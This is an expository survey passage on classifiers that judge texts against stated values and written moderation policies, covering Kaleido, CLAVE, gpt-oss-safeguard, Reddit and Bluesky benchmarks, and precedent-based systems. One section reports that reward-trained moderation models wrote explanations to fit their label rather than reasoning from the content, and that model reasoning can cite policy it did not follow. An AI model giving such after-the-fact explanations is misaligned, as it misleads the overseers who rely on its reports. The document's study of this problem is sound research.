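The generated texts varied in quality. Human judges found that 69% of the pay-gap texts were both relevant to the category and sexist, but only 25% of those on internalized sexism (sexism by women) were. The texts that failed this check stayed in the training data with the same labels. Using a larger generator raised BART's weighted F1 from 66.5, with texts from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT, to 74.4, with texts from the largest version. Adding more texts per category mostly did not help, perhaps because they added as much noise as information.

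### A shortcut to a perfect score

The test detects a model that ignores the value. Each account appears equally often with each of the three labels, so a model that uses only the account gets a third of the cases right, whatever it answers.

A model loses much less accuracy by ignoring the text. The 19 values condemn some form of sexism and the 19 counter-values are more permissive, so a model can tell them apart by their wording alone. A rule that answers "sexist" to every value and "non-sexist" to every counter-value gets everything right except the "not applicable" third, so its accuracy is 66.7%. If the irrelevant statements are evenly divided between values and counter-values, the rule's F1 is 0.8 for "sexist", 0.8 for "non-sexist" and 0 for "not applicable", which averages to 53.3 out of 100. The models that had only hand-labelled examples scored close to this and may have learned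 little more than the rule. On unseen values, even the best model had an accuracy of 58.1%, lower than the rule would have with balanced labels, although the model's F1 was slightly higher.

To get a perfect score, a model needs only one more piece of information, the topic of the text:

1. If the text and the value are about different topics, answer "not applicable".
2. If the topics match and the statement is a value, answer "sexist".
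3. If the topics match and the statement is a counter-value, answer "non-sexist".

The model doesn't need to use what a text says about the topic, because every text in the test is an account of sexism. Under the value of equal pay, "He earns more than I do for the same job" and "He and I earn the same for the same job" should get opposite labels. The shortcut labels both sexist, but the test doesn't reveal this mistake because it has no texts like the second. The model also learns the shortcut from the training set, where even a text that OPT-175B wrote when asked for non-sexist content is labeled "sexist" when it appears with the value.

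Real models fall well short of 100 because matching topics is difficult with 19 overlapping categories. When Parikh and colleagues had two people label the same accounts, their agreement per category averaged a kappa of 0.58. BART scored above 90 on the pay gap and on discrimination related to menstruation, where the generated texts shared relatively few words with other categories. It did badly on internalized sexism, which is defined by who is being sexist rather than by topic. A model that matched topics would produce this pattern, but so might a model that had learned from poor texts in that category, and we can't tell from the scores which happened.

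Some of the labels are also doubtful, and a model could be marked wrong for applying the counter-values as written. The counter-value "Some comments or behaviors can be considered banter" doesn't specify which ones, yet the test labels every account in that category as non-sexist under it. The counter-value for discrimination against mothers is that motherhood is honourable. An account of a boss shaming a pregnant employee surely conflicts with that, but its label under this scheme is "non-sexist". The pay-gap counter-value is a claim about why women earn less, so it sets no standard that a text could meet or breach.

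The labels also don't distinguish between a text and the act it describes. Parikh and colleagues quote a woman who overheard a co-worker saying that she should be in more team photos because she was pleasing to look at, which she called disgusting. Under the relevant values, her account would be labeled "sexist", which fits the co-worker's remark but not her complaint about it.

Bang and colleagues justify the task by noting that views of sexism differ between cultures, but their model has no separate input for culture, so only the counter-values can convey it. One counter-value refers to different codes of conduct in different cultures and religions, and another would keep women out of certain places during menstruation. The researchers wrote these statements themselves from the category descriptions and did not ask any community whether it held them. They want society, ethicists and social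 scientists to choose the values in real use. Even then, a user could not tell the model where an incident took place or how people there would have understood the words.

### Kaleido learns values from GPT-4

A model that has seen only 38 statements is unlikely to learn what a value is in general. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a model called Kaleido on ValuePrism, a dataset of 218,000 entries that cover about 4,200 different values as well as rights and duties. To build the dataset, they began with 31,000 short descriptions of situations that people had typed into the public demo of Delphi, a system that gives moral verdicts. For each situation, GPT-4 listed relevant values, rights and duties, explained how each one was connected to it, and stated whether each one supported the act, opposed it or could go either way.

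Kaleido judges a situation in two steps. Sorensen and colleagues give the example of telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. The model first estimates the probability that a value is relevant to the situation. It then estimates the value's valence, meaning whether the value supports or opposes the act. Together, these estimates translate into the three verdicts.

| Value | Relevant? | Valence | Verdict |
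|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Yes | Opposes | Conflicts |
| Friend's well-being | Yes | Supports | Conforms |
| Economic well-being | No | None needed | Not applicable |

None of the three verdicts is equivalent to the answer "either". In ValuePrism, the answer is "either" for whether honesty supports using a friend's coupon, because the description doesn't mention whether the friend agreed. "Either" is often the most accurate answer for a short text, but a classifier limited to the three verdicts has to pick one without enough information.

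Kaleido can also respond to what a text says about its topic. For "Leticia kisses Marco", the value of consent could support or oppose the kiss. When the researchers added that Marco doesn't agree, consent opposed it. When they instead added that he is ill, health became relevant and also opposed it. The researchers report the same behaviour in other situations they tried, but they did not measure how often it occurs. Bang and colleagues' test has no pairs of texts that differ only in such a detail.

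The relevance scores have a weakness that comes from how ValuePrism was built. GPT-4 listed only values it considered relevant, so Sorensen and colleagues borrowed values from other situations to serve as irrelevant ones. One training example pairs punctuality with cooking a dinner that only the cook likes. Most such pairs are easy to reject by topic, but some may be mislabeled, since a borrowed value could apply to the situation even though GPT-4 left it out. As the researchers acknowledge, the model really learns to predict whether GPT-4 would have listed a value.

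For each of 700 values, rights and duties, 18 people said whether it was relevant to a given act. The correlation between Kaleido's relevance score and the share of people who said yes was only 0.25 to 0.31, depending on the size of the model, and the largest model had the lowest. Kaleido was much more dependable on valence, which is whether a value supports an act. Crowdworkers accepted 92.6% of the largest model's valence answers, nearly the same as the 93.1% they accepted from GPT-4.

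This matters when the system combines several values into one verdict on an act a:

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

This is a weighted sum of the valences V(v|a), with the relevance score R used as the weight instead of importance. Whether honesty outweighs a friend's feelings therefore depends largely on how likely GPT-4 was to mention each of them. Users can set the weight of a value to zero. On one set of moral stories, this method was right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for always giving the most common answer. On a set of everyday social norms, it was right 48% of the time, compared with 47% for the same baseline.

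The user can type in any value, such as "respect", but Kaleido learned what that value requires from GPT-4's examples, so part of the standard stays implicit. Sorensen and colleagues warn that these examples may reflect the values of majority groups. To check, they asked 613 people from varied backgrounds about a sample of entries and found no significant differences between groups, but all 613 lived in the United States. In a separate quality check, all three annotators approved 91% of the entries. They saw finished entries with explanations, though, and it is easier to agree with a plausible explanation than to arrive at the same answer alone.

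Kaleido's explanations are weak evidence of how it reached a verdict, because it generates them as a separate task. In one published output, a driver honks ten times at someone who cut in. Kaleido classifies "respect for others" as opposing the honking, but its explanation is that honking may show respect by expressing concern for people's well-being.

Later projects have built on both the dataset and the model. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) added a second layer of machine labelling by using a language model to assign ValuePrism's entries to Schwartz's ten values. Ten psychologists marked a sample of 3,000 assignments as correct or wrong. In *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a successor model, ValueLlama, on ValuePrism and items from psychological questionnaires. They tested it on 200 questionnaire items covering 50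 values that were in neither training set.

| Model | Accuracy on relevance | Accuracy on valence |
|---|---|---|
| Kaleido | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| ValueLlama | 90.0% | 91.5% |

ValueLlama did far better on unseen values than Bang and colleagues' models, though on easier material. Psychologists write questionnaire items to express one value clearly, and ValueLlama had trained on other items of the same kind. A model that always answered "supports" would have scored 73% on valence.

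*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) uses Kaleido and ValueLlama as ready-made components. It cites the 91% approval rate as evidence of Kaleido's quality, but that figure is for GPT-4's entries in ValuePrism, not Kaleido's output. A user could easily overestimate the combined system as a result.

### CLAVE divides the work between two models

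Kaleido can accept a new value, but a user who disagrees with its interpretation of that value cannot easily correct it. *CLAVE* (Yao, Yi and Xie, 2024) presents a system that learns a particular interpretation from a modest number of labelled examples. Its task is almost the same as Bang and colleagues', with the labels "adhere to", "oppose to" and "unrelated to". The texts are mostly language models' answers to provocative questions.

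CLAVE uses a large model and a small one because they have opposite weaknesses. The large model can handle many kinds of text but tends to apply its existing interpretation of a value. The small model can be fine-tuned to apply a different interpretation, but it may fail when the wording or subject changes. CLAVE connects the two through "value concepts", which are short, general descriptions of what a text does that is relevant to the value.

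1. The large model reads groups of similar labelled examples and writes down concepts that account for the labels. The system merges concepts that mean nearly the same thing and keeps the rest as a pool for that value.
2. When a new text arrives, the large model extracts concepts from it. The system looks up the closest matches in the pool and uses the new concepts as they are if nothing comes close enough.
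3. The small model receives the text, the definition of the value and the concepts. It chooses the label.

For instance, a language model refuses to tell one person how to burn down a house for the insurance money and another how to join a terrorist organization. The two refusals have few words in common, but CLAVE describes both with the concept "discouraging illegal activities and advising lawful actions", which the small model has learned to associate with the value of security.

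To add a value system, a developer collects labelled examples, has the large model extract concepts and fine-tunes the small model again. Yao and colleagues say this takes fewer than 100 labelled examples per value. Their full training sets are larger, with up to 100 examples for each label, or about 250 for each of Schwartz's values. This is a small effort for a research team, but it doesn't provide the service Bang and colleagues had in mind, in which a user types in a new value and gets a verdict immediately.

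Yao and colleagues also built a test set, ValEval, with more than 13,000 labelled cases. It covers Schwartz's ten values, a list of social risks, and the five moral foundations of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, such as care and loyalty. In one part of the set, some texts are reworded without changing the label, while others are edited as little as possible to reverse it. Bang and colleagues' test lacked the second kind of edit, which helps identify models that only match topics, because they will miss the reversal. The published accuracy combines both kinds, so it doesn't show how often systems labelled the reversed cases correctly.

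The table gives accuracy on Schwartz's values in per cent.

| System | Original texts | Edited texts | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, plain prompt | 54 | 68 | 72 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned alone | 76 | 71 | 76 |
| CLAVE with Mistral-7B | 75 | 75 | 82 |
| Kaleido | 35 | 51 | 60 |
| Crowdworkers | 60 | 69 | 89 |

On familiar texts, the small model does as well alone as it does with the large one. The concepts help when the text is edited or the scenario is new, as Yao and colleagues intended. Kaleido scores low partly because it was trained on one-line descriptions of acts and here had to judge whole exchanges.

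CLAVE also beat the crowdworkers on two of the three sets, but it had trained on labels from the same process that produced the reference labels. The annotators in that process included students of psychology and sociology, and CLAVE had learned how they applied Schwartz's definitions. The crowdworkers had to work this out for themselves, so the result doesn't mean that CLAVE understands values better than people do.

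The result for new scenarios may be less impressive than it looks. Three elaborate prompting methods for a large model all scored exactly 82.35% on that set, although they scored 16%, 25% and 41% on the original texts. Most likely, all three gave nearly every text the same label, which is the correct one for about 82% of the set. If so, CLAVE, which scored 82.45% with one small model and 83.71% with another, did barely better than a program that gives every text that label. Macro-F1 would show whether this explanation is right, but Yao and colleagues report only accuracy. For new scenarios under the moral foundations, CLAVE was right in about 35% of cases, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common labels.

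CLAVE has since become part of a public website that compares 33 language models on 27 dimensions from four value systems (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Value Compass Benchmarks*). The site's software generates questions meant to bring out differences between the models, collects their answers and uses CLAVE to decide which values each answer reflects. A model's score for a value is the average over its answers.

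Culture plays a part only after CLAVE has finished, when the site correlates a model's ten scores for Schwartz's values with scores that social scientists have obtained through large surveys for countries such as China, the UK and the US. The comparison can show that a model gives tradition about as much weight as people in a certain country do, but not whether its answers would count as respectful of tradition there, because CLAVE applies the same concepts to every answer regardless of the country. Yao and colleagues had noted that ValEval is mainly in English and may favour the concerns of English-speaking regions.

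### Doing it with a prompt

By 2026, researchers who need this kind of judgement often skip the training. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) used GPT-4o to label autocomplete suggestions as supporting, contradicting or neutral towards 15 value statements. For example, the suggestion "i enjoyed them with my friends" supports the statement that friends are very important. Bang and colleagues needed 10,722 training examples for the same three-way task. Most of the suggestions GPT-4o labelled were neutral, and very few contradicted a value. A classifier could therefore be right most of the time on ordinary writing by always answering "neutral", so a test with equal numbers of each label is a poor guide to how well it would perform on such writing.

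Other systems only need to judge which values are relevant to a text, not whether the text conforms to them. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) prompts a large model to rate the relevance of each of Schwartz's 19 values to a user's query as 0, 0.5 or 1. It multiplies each rating by the importance the user gave that value in a questionnaire, and uses the values with the highest products to steer the answer. Taking importance from the user avoids Kaleido's problem with weights.

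Developers still combine small and large models, partly to save money. *EAVIT* (2025) reverses CLAVE's order. A small fine-tuned model proposes a few candidate values and a large model makes the final choice, so the prompt needs to define only those candidates. If the small model misses a value, the large model can't choose it.

Prompted models also disagree with one another about direction. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, had several language models rate texts on a scale from −10 for strong opposition to a value to +10 for strong support. For 48% of the items, some models gave a positive score and others a negative one. Kim and colleagues therefore had the models compare texts, usually two at a time, and calculated a strength θ for each text from the results. The chance that text A ranks above text B is

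P(A above B) = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB)

If A has a strength of 2 and B has a strength of 1, A wins 73% of the time. After Kim and colleagues rescaled the strengths to run from −10 to +10, the share of items with conflicting signs fell to 29%. Agreement with human labels on whether a text supports or opposes the value rose from 82.5% to 86.8%.

Ranking can show that one text conforms to a value better than another, but not that either text conforms. Strengths of 7 and 6 also give A a 73% chance, because the formula uses only the difference between them. The zero point depends on the rescaling and on which texts are in the collection. A moderator would still have to decide where on the scale a breach begins, as users of a toxicity score do.

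*MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested prompting on 16 datasets, including parts of ValEval. Its best method was to ask a model about all the values in a list at once instead of one at a time. On Reddit comments, this raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 for the moral foundation of authority from 0.21 to 0.43, probably because including the whole list in the prompt helps the model distinguish similar values. A fine-tuned model did better on the kinds of text it was trained on, but prompting did better on new kinds. The task was only to detect which values are relevant to a text, not whether the text conforms to them.

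Chen and colleagues also tried adding a definition of each moral foundation to the prompt and found no significant improvement. The foundations are well known, so the models' training data presumably included descriptions of them, making the names alone sufficient. This works as long as the user means the usual thing by "authority". A user who defines it differently needs a model that follows the supplied definition, and testing with the standard definition can't show whether a model does that.

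## Can a language model simply be handed a written policy?

A value stated in a single phrase leaves much of the verdict to whoever applies it, so platforms write long rules for their moderators. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counts about 3,000 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,000 in Meta's. In policy-conditioned moderation, the developer puts such a policy in a large language model's prompt with each text and asks whether the text breaks it. A rewritten rule should then take effect with the next verdict.

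Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, describe how this works at Meta. The prompt q joins three pieces:

q = [instruction; policy; content]

The instruction defines the task and the answer format. The content can include facts about the author, such as the country stated on the account, which is a proxy for culture. The model returns its reasoning r, a label y (violation or no violation) and a probability that the text breaks the policy. The developer applies a decision threshold to this probability.

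That probability is less useful than it looks. By the time the model gives it, the reasoning has usually reached a conclusion, so the number sits close to 0 or 1 and moving the threshold changes little. Liu and colleagues therefore had the model reason through each text N times and averaged the results:

P(y | q) ≈ (1/N) Σ P(y | rᵢ, q)

If four runs give 0.98, 0.97, 0.02 and 0.99, the average is 0.74, which shows that one run gave the opposite result. The benefit of adding runs levelled off at about four, but four runs take roughly four times as much compute as one.

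### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two publicly downloadable models that apply whatever policy the developer supplies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as an open version of an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner to judge content under written policies, rewarding it when its verdict matched a human expert's.

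The main test in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) puts several policies into the prompt at once and requires the model to classify each text under every policy. Multi-policy accuracy is the share of texts for which every classification matches the reference label, so a single mistake makes the text count as wrong.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
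| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1% |

A model that scores 46.3% could still be right in most of its verdicts, because a text counts as correct only if the model gets every policy right. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right for 0.86⁵ = 47% of texts. OpenAI reports neither the number of policies nor the accuracy on each, so outsiders can't work out how often the model's individual verdicts are right. The comparison between models is easier to interpret. Training on policy judgements added 14 points to the larger model's score and put it slightly ahead of GPT-5. Some of that lead may come from learning how OpenAI's experts apply policies,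 since OpenAI also produced the reference labels. On a public set of chatbot queries, GPT-5 was ahead, with an F1 score of 81.0 against 79.3.

OpenAI expects a dedicated classifier to outperform gpt-oss-safeguard when a developer can train the classifier on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples, particularly for more complex risks. It recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when a harm is new or changing, when examples are scarce, or when good explanations matter more than speed. gpt-oss-safeguard is therefore well suited to judging what a single office finds offensive, because nobody has tens of thousands of labelled remarks from one office.

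### A policy for "avoid giving offence"

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy in four parts: an instruction, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the policy, and borderline examples. It also advises telling the model what to do with unclear cases. The left-hand column below is an invented policy along these lines.

| Policy text | What it settles | What the model must still fill in |
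|---|---|---|
| **Instruction.** Judge the act that the text describes. Answer "conforms", "conflicts" or "not applicable". | The verdict is about the behaviour, as a manager would want, and not about the post. | Which act counts if the text describes several |
| **Definition.** An act gives offence if most people in the stated setting would take it as an insult to its target. | The speaker's intention doesn't matter, and neither does one person's unusual sensitivity. | What most people there take as an insult |
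| **Scope.** The value applies whenever someone addresses, judges or mocks another person. | A blunt remark that offends nobody conforms. "The meeting starts at ten" is not applicable. | Whether correcting a document counts as judging its writer |
| **Exception.** Accurate criticism of someone's work in private conforms, even if it hurts. | She may tell her colleague about the errors when they are alone. | Whether the criticism was accurate, and whether a message to three people is private |
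| **Borderline cases.** "She told him in front of the team that his plan was full of errors" conflicts where public criticism is an insult and conforms where it is routine. "She sighed all through his presentation" conflicts in both. | An act can give offence without any insulting words. | How far the examples reach, for instance to praise that everybody hears as sarcasm |
| **Missing facts.** If the verdict depends on a setting that nobody has described, refer the text to a person. | The model shouldn't guess the office's habits. | Noticing that the verdict depends on the setting |

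Suppose the model receives a new sentence, "He told her in the team chat that her figures were wrong." One person is judging another's work, so the value applies. The exception doesn't apply, because the whole team can read the chat. The verdict then depends on the definition, which depends on the setting. If the prompt adds that people in this office correct each other openly, the sentence conforms. If it adds only the name of a country, the model should refer the text to a person. The policy could instead state that public criticism never gives offence, but in an office where people feel otherwise, the model would have to choose between the written norm and the local one.

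The exception also ranks accurate criticism above hurt feelings, which brings part of "honest criticism helps people improve" into the policy for "avoid giving offence". Someone had to make that choice, and a user who entered only "avoid giving offence" might not have made it. Because the choice is now written down, the user can find it and delete it.

OpenAI suggests 400 to 600 tokens (pieces of words) as the best length for a policy, although the model can handle about 10,000. It also advises against words like "usually", which can confuse the model. Removing such words can make a rule about a social norm clearer but less accurate. For example, "Public criticism is usually an insult here" may be the most accurate description of the norm in an office.

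### What more detailed rules achieve

Majumdar and colleagues tested whether a fuller policy leads to better verdicts. They collected 4,000 Bluesky posts, many with images, and labelled them by hand using Bluesky's definitions. They then gave several models the short definition of each label alone, with Bluesky's general principles, with detailed rules and exceptions, or with both. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers had a language model draft many of the detailed rules from other documents.

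With only the definitions, models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Only about 27 of those posts broke the policy, so classifying a few posts differently can change the score substantially.

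A policy can state a definition and its exceptions clearly but leave their relative weight implicit, so detail alone doesn't settle every case. Bluesky's label "rude" covers crude language and disrespectful comments "without constructive purpose", a qualification similar to the office policy's exception for accurate criticism. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 often disagreed about this label even though both had the full text. When Gemma labelled a post rude and Qwen labelled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition and Qwen the exceptions. Two of the researchers judged which decision was better, and they agreed with each other in only 40% of these cases.

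### Local rules on Reddit

Reddit is a harder test, because each of its communities, called subreddits, writes its own rules. An early experiment, *Watch Your Language*, gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 subreddits and asked it to moderate real comments. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 1,989 subreddits and 13,371 violations in nine languages. It pairs each rule-breaking comment with one from the same discussion that no moderator had objected to. The model receives the subreddit's description and all its rules, and chooses either the rule that was broken or "no rules broken".

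GPT-5.2, set to reason at length and given the whole discussion with its images, scored 57.6%, compared with 50% for a program that always answers "no rules broken". It did best on rules that most communities share, with 69% on civility and 63% on self-promotion. On rules about relevance, evidence and low-effort comments, it scored between 43% and 47%, worse than the program that always gives the same answer.

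The model gets no credit for noticing a violation if it chooses a different rule from the one the moderators applied. In one example from a subreddit about Santa Monica, a user tells another "You must work for Dell" and insults a businessman. The model chose the rule on respecting others, but the moderators had applied a separate rule against calling people paid shills. Some of the comments in the compliant half may also break rules that volunteer moderators didn't enforce. The results are therefore better evidence that GPT-5.2 can't reproduce a community's own use of its rules than that it can hardly recognise violations.

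A written policy may not give a language model enough information to apply it. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) used past moderation decisions to find which expressions communities tend to remove, and found that communities with seemingly the same norm enforce it differently, for example in how much rough language they tolerate. *Asking For It* (Samory, Pamfile and colleagues, 2025) trained models on past decisions to read a community's full set of rules and pick the one that applies. Such training can capture unwritten habits, but it loses part of the advantage of a written policy, which is that anyone can edit it.

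### Precedents instead of rules

A prompt can also contain past decisions instead of a written policy. Majumdar and colleagues gave models ten of Bluesky's own decisions for each label, plus ten safe posts. Typical examples of each label worked best, and Gemini 3.5 did almost as well with them as with the rules, scoring 0.59 against 0.60. Examples chosen for similarity to the new post worked worst because they led the models to flag too many posts, especially as rude. Labelling with examples cost 2.7 times as much as labelling with the rules for Gemini 3.5, and 32 times as much for GPT-5.6. Many of the examples contained images, so the difference would probably be smaller for text.

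Rules and precedents can work together. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary language and return a choice and a confidence value without writing out any reasoning. Both received the full list of rules, first alone and then with the five most similar past cases. The table shows how often they chose exactly the right answer.

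| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and cases | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large subreddits | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| PluRule's test set | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

The precedents helped Jev every time, which fits the idea that they contain information missing from the rules. Laya gained little on Reddit and remained poor on Facebook's policy, so a model must also be able to use the precedents. On PluRule's test set, Jev scored even higher, 58.3%, when it had only the precedents and could choose only among the rules they mentioned. But it identified the broken rule in only 26.5% of violations. Most of its score came from answering "no rules broken", which is the correct answer in half the cases.

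*Case as Judge* goes further and leaves the written policy out of the decision. In this work, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe CaseLaw, a system for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that decides by looking up precedents:

1. A trained model summarises the new post, keeping the phrases that might make it risky.
2. A second model turns the summary into a list of numbers and finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000.
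3. Each case votes for its own label, provided it is similar enough to the new post. The required similarity differs from case to case.
4. The label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough, a person decides.

Moderators change the policy by changing the labels in the library. Lu and colleagues tested this on posts about antagonism between men and women, which experts had sorted into four levels of risk. New exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. CaseLaw's average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, while that of a fine-tuned model fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. A general model that had only the policy in its prompt scored about 50% before the change, which fits OpenAI's expectation that many labelled examples work better than a policy alone.

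CaseLaw reduces the need for training but not for judgement. If the changed posts were spread evenly, about 8,000 cases in its library needed new labels, whereas a written policy would have needed a few new sentences. The comparison with rival methods is also uneven, because one of them had to keep using the old precedents. Users can inspect the standard by looking up the cases that decided a verdict, but no document states what those cases have in common.

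### Does the verdict depend on the policy?

A model can score well on a written policy without using much of it, since most policies forbid things that models already treat as harmful. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested this by deleting from the prompt only the rule that a text had broken, so that the correct verdict became "safe". In a second test they kept all the rules but changed their order, which shouldn't change the verdict.

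| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, new order | Changed to "safe" after the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 76% | 73% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77% | 78% | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 82% | 74% | 36% |

DynaGuard, the only one of the three models built to apply user-written policies, had the highest accuracy but did worst on the deletion test. In nearly two thirds of cases, it kept flagging a text that no longer broke the rule in question. Some of these verdicts may be defensible if another rule covered the same text, but that applies equally to the other models. All three models are small, and larger ones may follow a policy more closely. *The Gray Area* (2026) tested eleven prompt wordings for Reddit moderation and found that the wording mattered less as models got larger.

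Stronger models still have trouble when the policy changes but the content doesn't. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pairing each of 265 pictures with seven or eight policies on average. For example, a medical site might allow a nude picture that a family site forbids. GPT-5.4 was right in 68% of cases, but it scored 46 out of 100 on a measure that gives credit only for responding correctly when the right verdict on a picture changes. One small model had an F1 of 61 but scored 2 on this measure.

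Song and colleagues then trained their own model on pairs of prompts with the same picture, one with a policy that forbids it and one with a policy that allows it. Part of the training penalty is

L = max(0, m − (s₁ − s₂))

Here s₁ is the model's score for "unsafe" under the forbidding policy, s₂ is its score under the permissive one, and m is the gap that the developer wants between them. If m is 1, scores of 2.0 and 0.5 bring no penalty. A model that ignores the policy gives the same score twice and gets a penalty of 1 on every pair, even if it is good at recognising harmful pictures. The resulting model scored 72 on changes of verdict. It had learned to read policies better, but it still did worse on new kinds of policy (an F1 of 67) than on the kinds it had trained on (87). *SingGuard* (2026) takes a similar approach and also trains on newly invented rules, on the grounds that a new policy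 in the prompt doesn't guarantee a new judgement.

Training on one fixed standard can make it harder for a model to apply a different written policy. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's policy to Llama Guard, a safety model trained on its own list of harms, and to the general model Meta built it from. On random posts, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.24, compared with 0.44 for the general model.

### Reasons, speed and price

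Policy-conditioned models usually explain their verdicts, and a user might hope to check from the explanation whether the model followed the policy. Liu and colleagues' experiments give grounds for caution. They trained models on three of Meta's moderation tasks by reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to each text, and each answer earns a reward R. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage A over the group:

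A = (R − μ) / σ

μ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation. If two of four answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. With a few hundred labelled examples, this often matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on tens of thousands. A developer with few examples may therefore not need to settle for a policy alone. But the three tasks were fixed, so the result gives no evidence about how well the trained models would follow a changed policy.

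When the reward depended mainly on the final label, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Liu and colleagues also found that the models wrote reasons to fit the label instead of reasoning from the content. They added rewards for suitable length and for reasoning that met a checklist, which another language model could assess. F1 on one task rose from 0.49 to 0.61 for one model and from 0.47 to 0.60 for another, though the margins of error overlap. The checklist makes an explanation more likely to refer to the right parts of the policy, but meeting it doesn't show that those parts produced the verdict.

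OpenAI put no such pressure on the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard, partly so that developers could study it. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can still contain invented material, including wording that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt. Changing the policy is a better way to check what the model relied on than reading its explanation. For example, a developer could delete the office policy's exception for private criticism and resubmit "She told him privately that his plan was full of errors, and he was deeply insulted." If most people in the office would also be insulted, the verdict should change from "conforms" to "conflicts". If it doesn't, the model wasn't relying on the exception, even if its explanation cited it.

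Reasoning also takes time. In Song and colleagues' test, one small model needed 0.09 seconds per picture without reasoning and 20 seconds with it, while its score for handling changes of verdict rose from 4 to 18. Li and colleagues' system, LPG, replaces written reasoning with ten internal steps and runs about 11 times faster than a similar model that reasons in words. It still identifies the rule that a text has broken, but nobody can read the reasoning behind the verdict.

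Majumdar and colleagues paid up to $49 to have Gemini 3.5 judge their 4,000 posts, or about 1.2 cents a post. At Perspective API's peak of 500 million requests a day, that would come to about $6 million a day, although text without images would be cheaper. OpenAI has devoted as much as 16% of the computing power in some of its launches to safety reasoning. To limit the computing needed, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content that needs closer review and sends only that to Safety Reasoner. These first filters learned from labelled examples, so which texts get checked against the written policy depends on a standard implicit in those examples. If the office extended its policy to cover sarcastic praise, the developer would have to adjust the first filter too, or the new rule would seldom be applied.

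## How reliably can values be detected in text?

A classifier has to detect that a value applies to a text before it can judge whether the text conforms to the value or conflicts with it. If it misses the value, it will label a breach "not applicable". Researchers have measured detection more thoroughly than any other part of the task, mostly by testing whether models can identify which of Schwartz's 19 values a sentence appeals to.

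The main test is ValueEval'24, a contest in which research teams built systems for the same data. The data come from a collection of 2,354 news articles and 294 excerpts from party manifestos, which Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues describe in *ValuesML* (2026). The collection has 74,231 sentences in nine languages: Bulgarian, Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Turkish. The 66 annotators, who worked in a separate team for each language, had research experience with human or cultural values. They marked each passage that expressed a value and chose which value it was. Two people annotated most of the texts, and curators settled their disagreements.

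*Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) paraphrases two of the sentences. One, that loud underwater noise harms marine animals, appeals to universalism: nature. The other, that an apprenticeship should not rule out university, appeals to both achievement and self-direction: action.

The annotators also recorded whether the text presents the value as attained or as held back. The sentence about marine animals would presumably count as held back, which is close to "conflicts" for the situation it describes. But the contest's official scoring merges the two, so a high score would show that a system had detected the value, but not that it could tell protecting marine animals from harming them.

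Team leaders picked news articles that seemed likely to express values, because most ordinary reporting expresses few, so the sentences are not a random sample of news. About half of the sentences in the collection express a value. When a sentence expressed more than one, curators usually kept only the dominant value, so a system that correctly detects a second one may lose points.

### How well the annotators agreed

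Scharfbillig and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between annotators with what chance would produce:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were distributed at random. As with Fleiss' kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For the 19 values, alpha was 0.486, so the annotators disagreed about half as much as they would have if the labels were random. If random labels differed in 90% of cases, for example, the annotators' labels would differ in about 46%.

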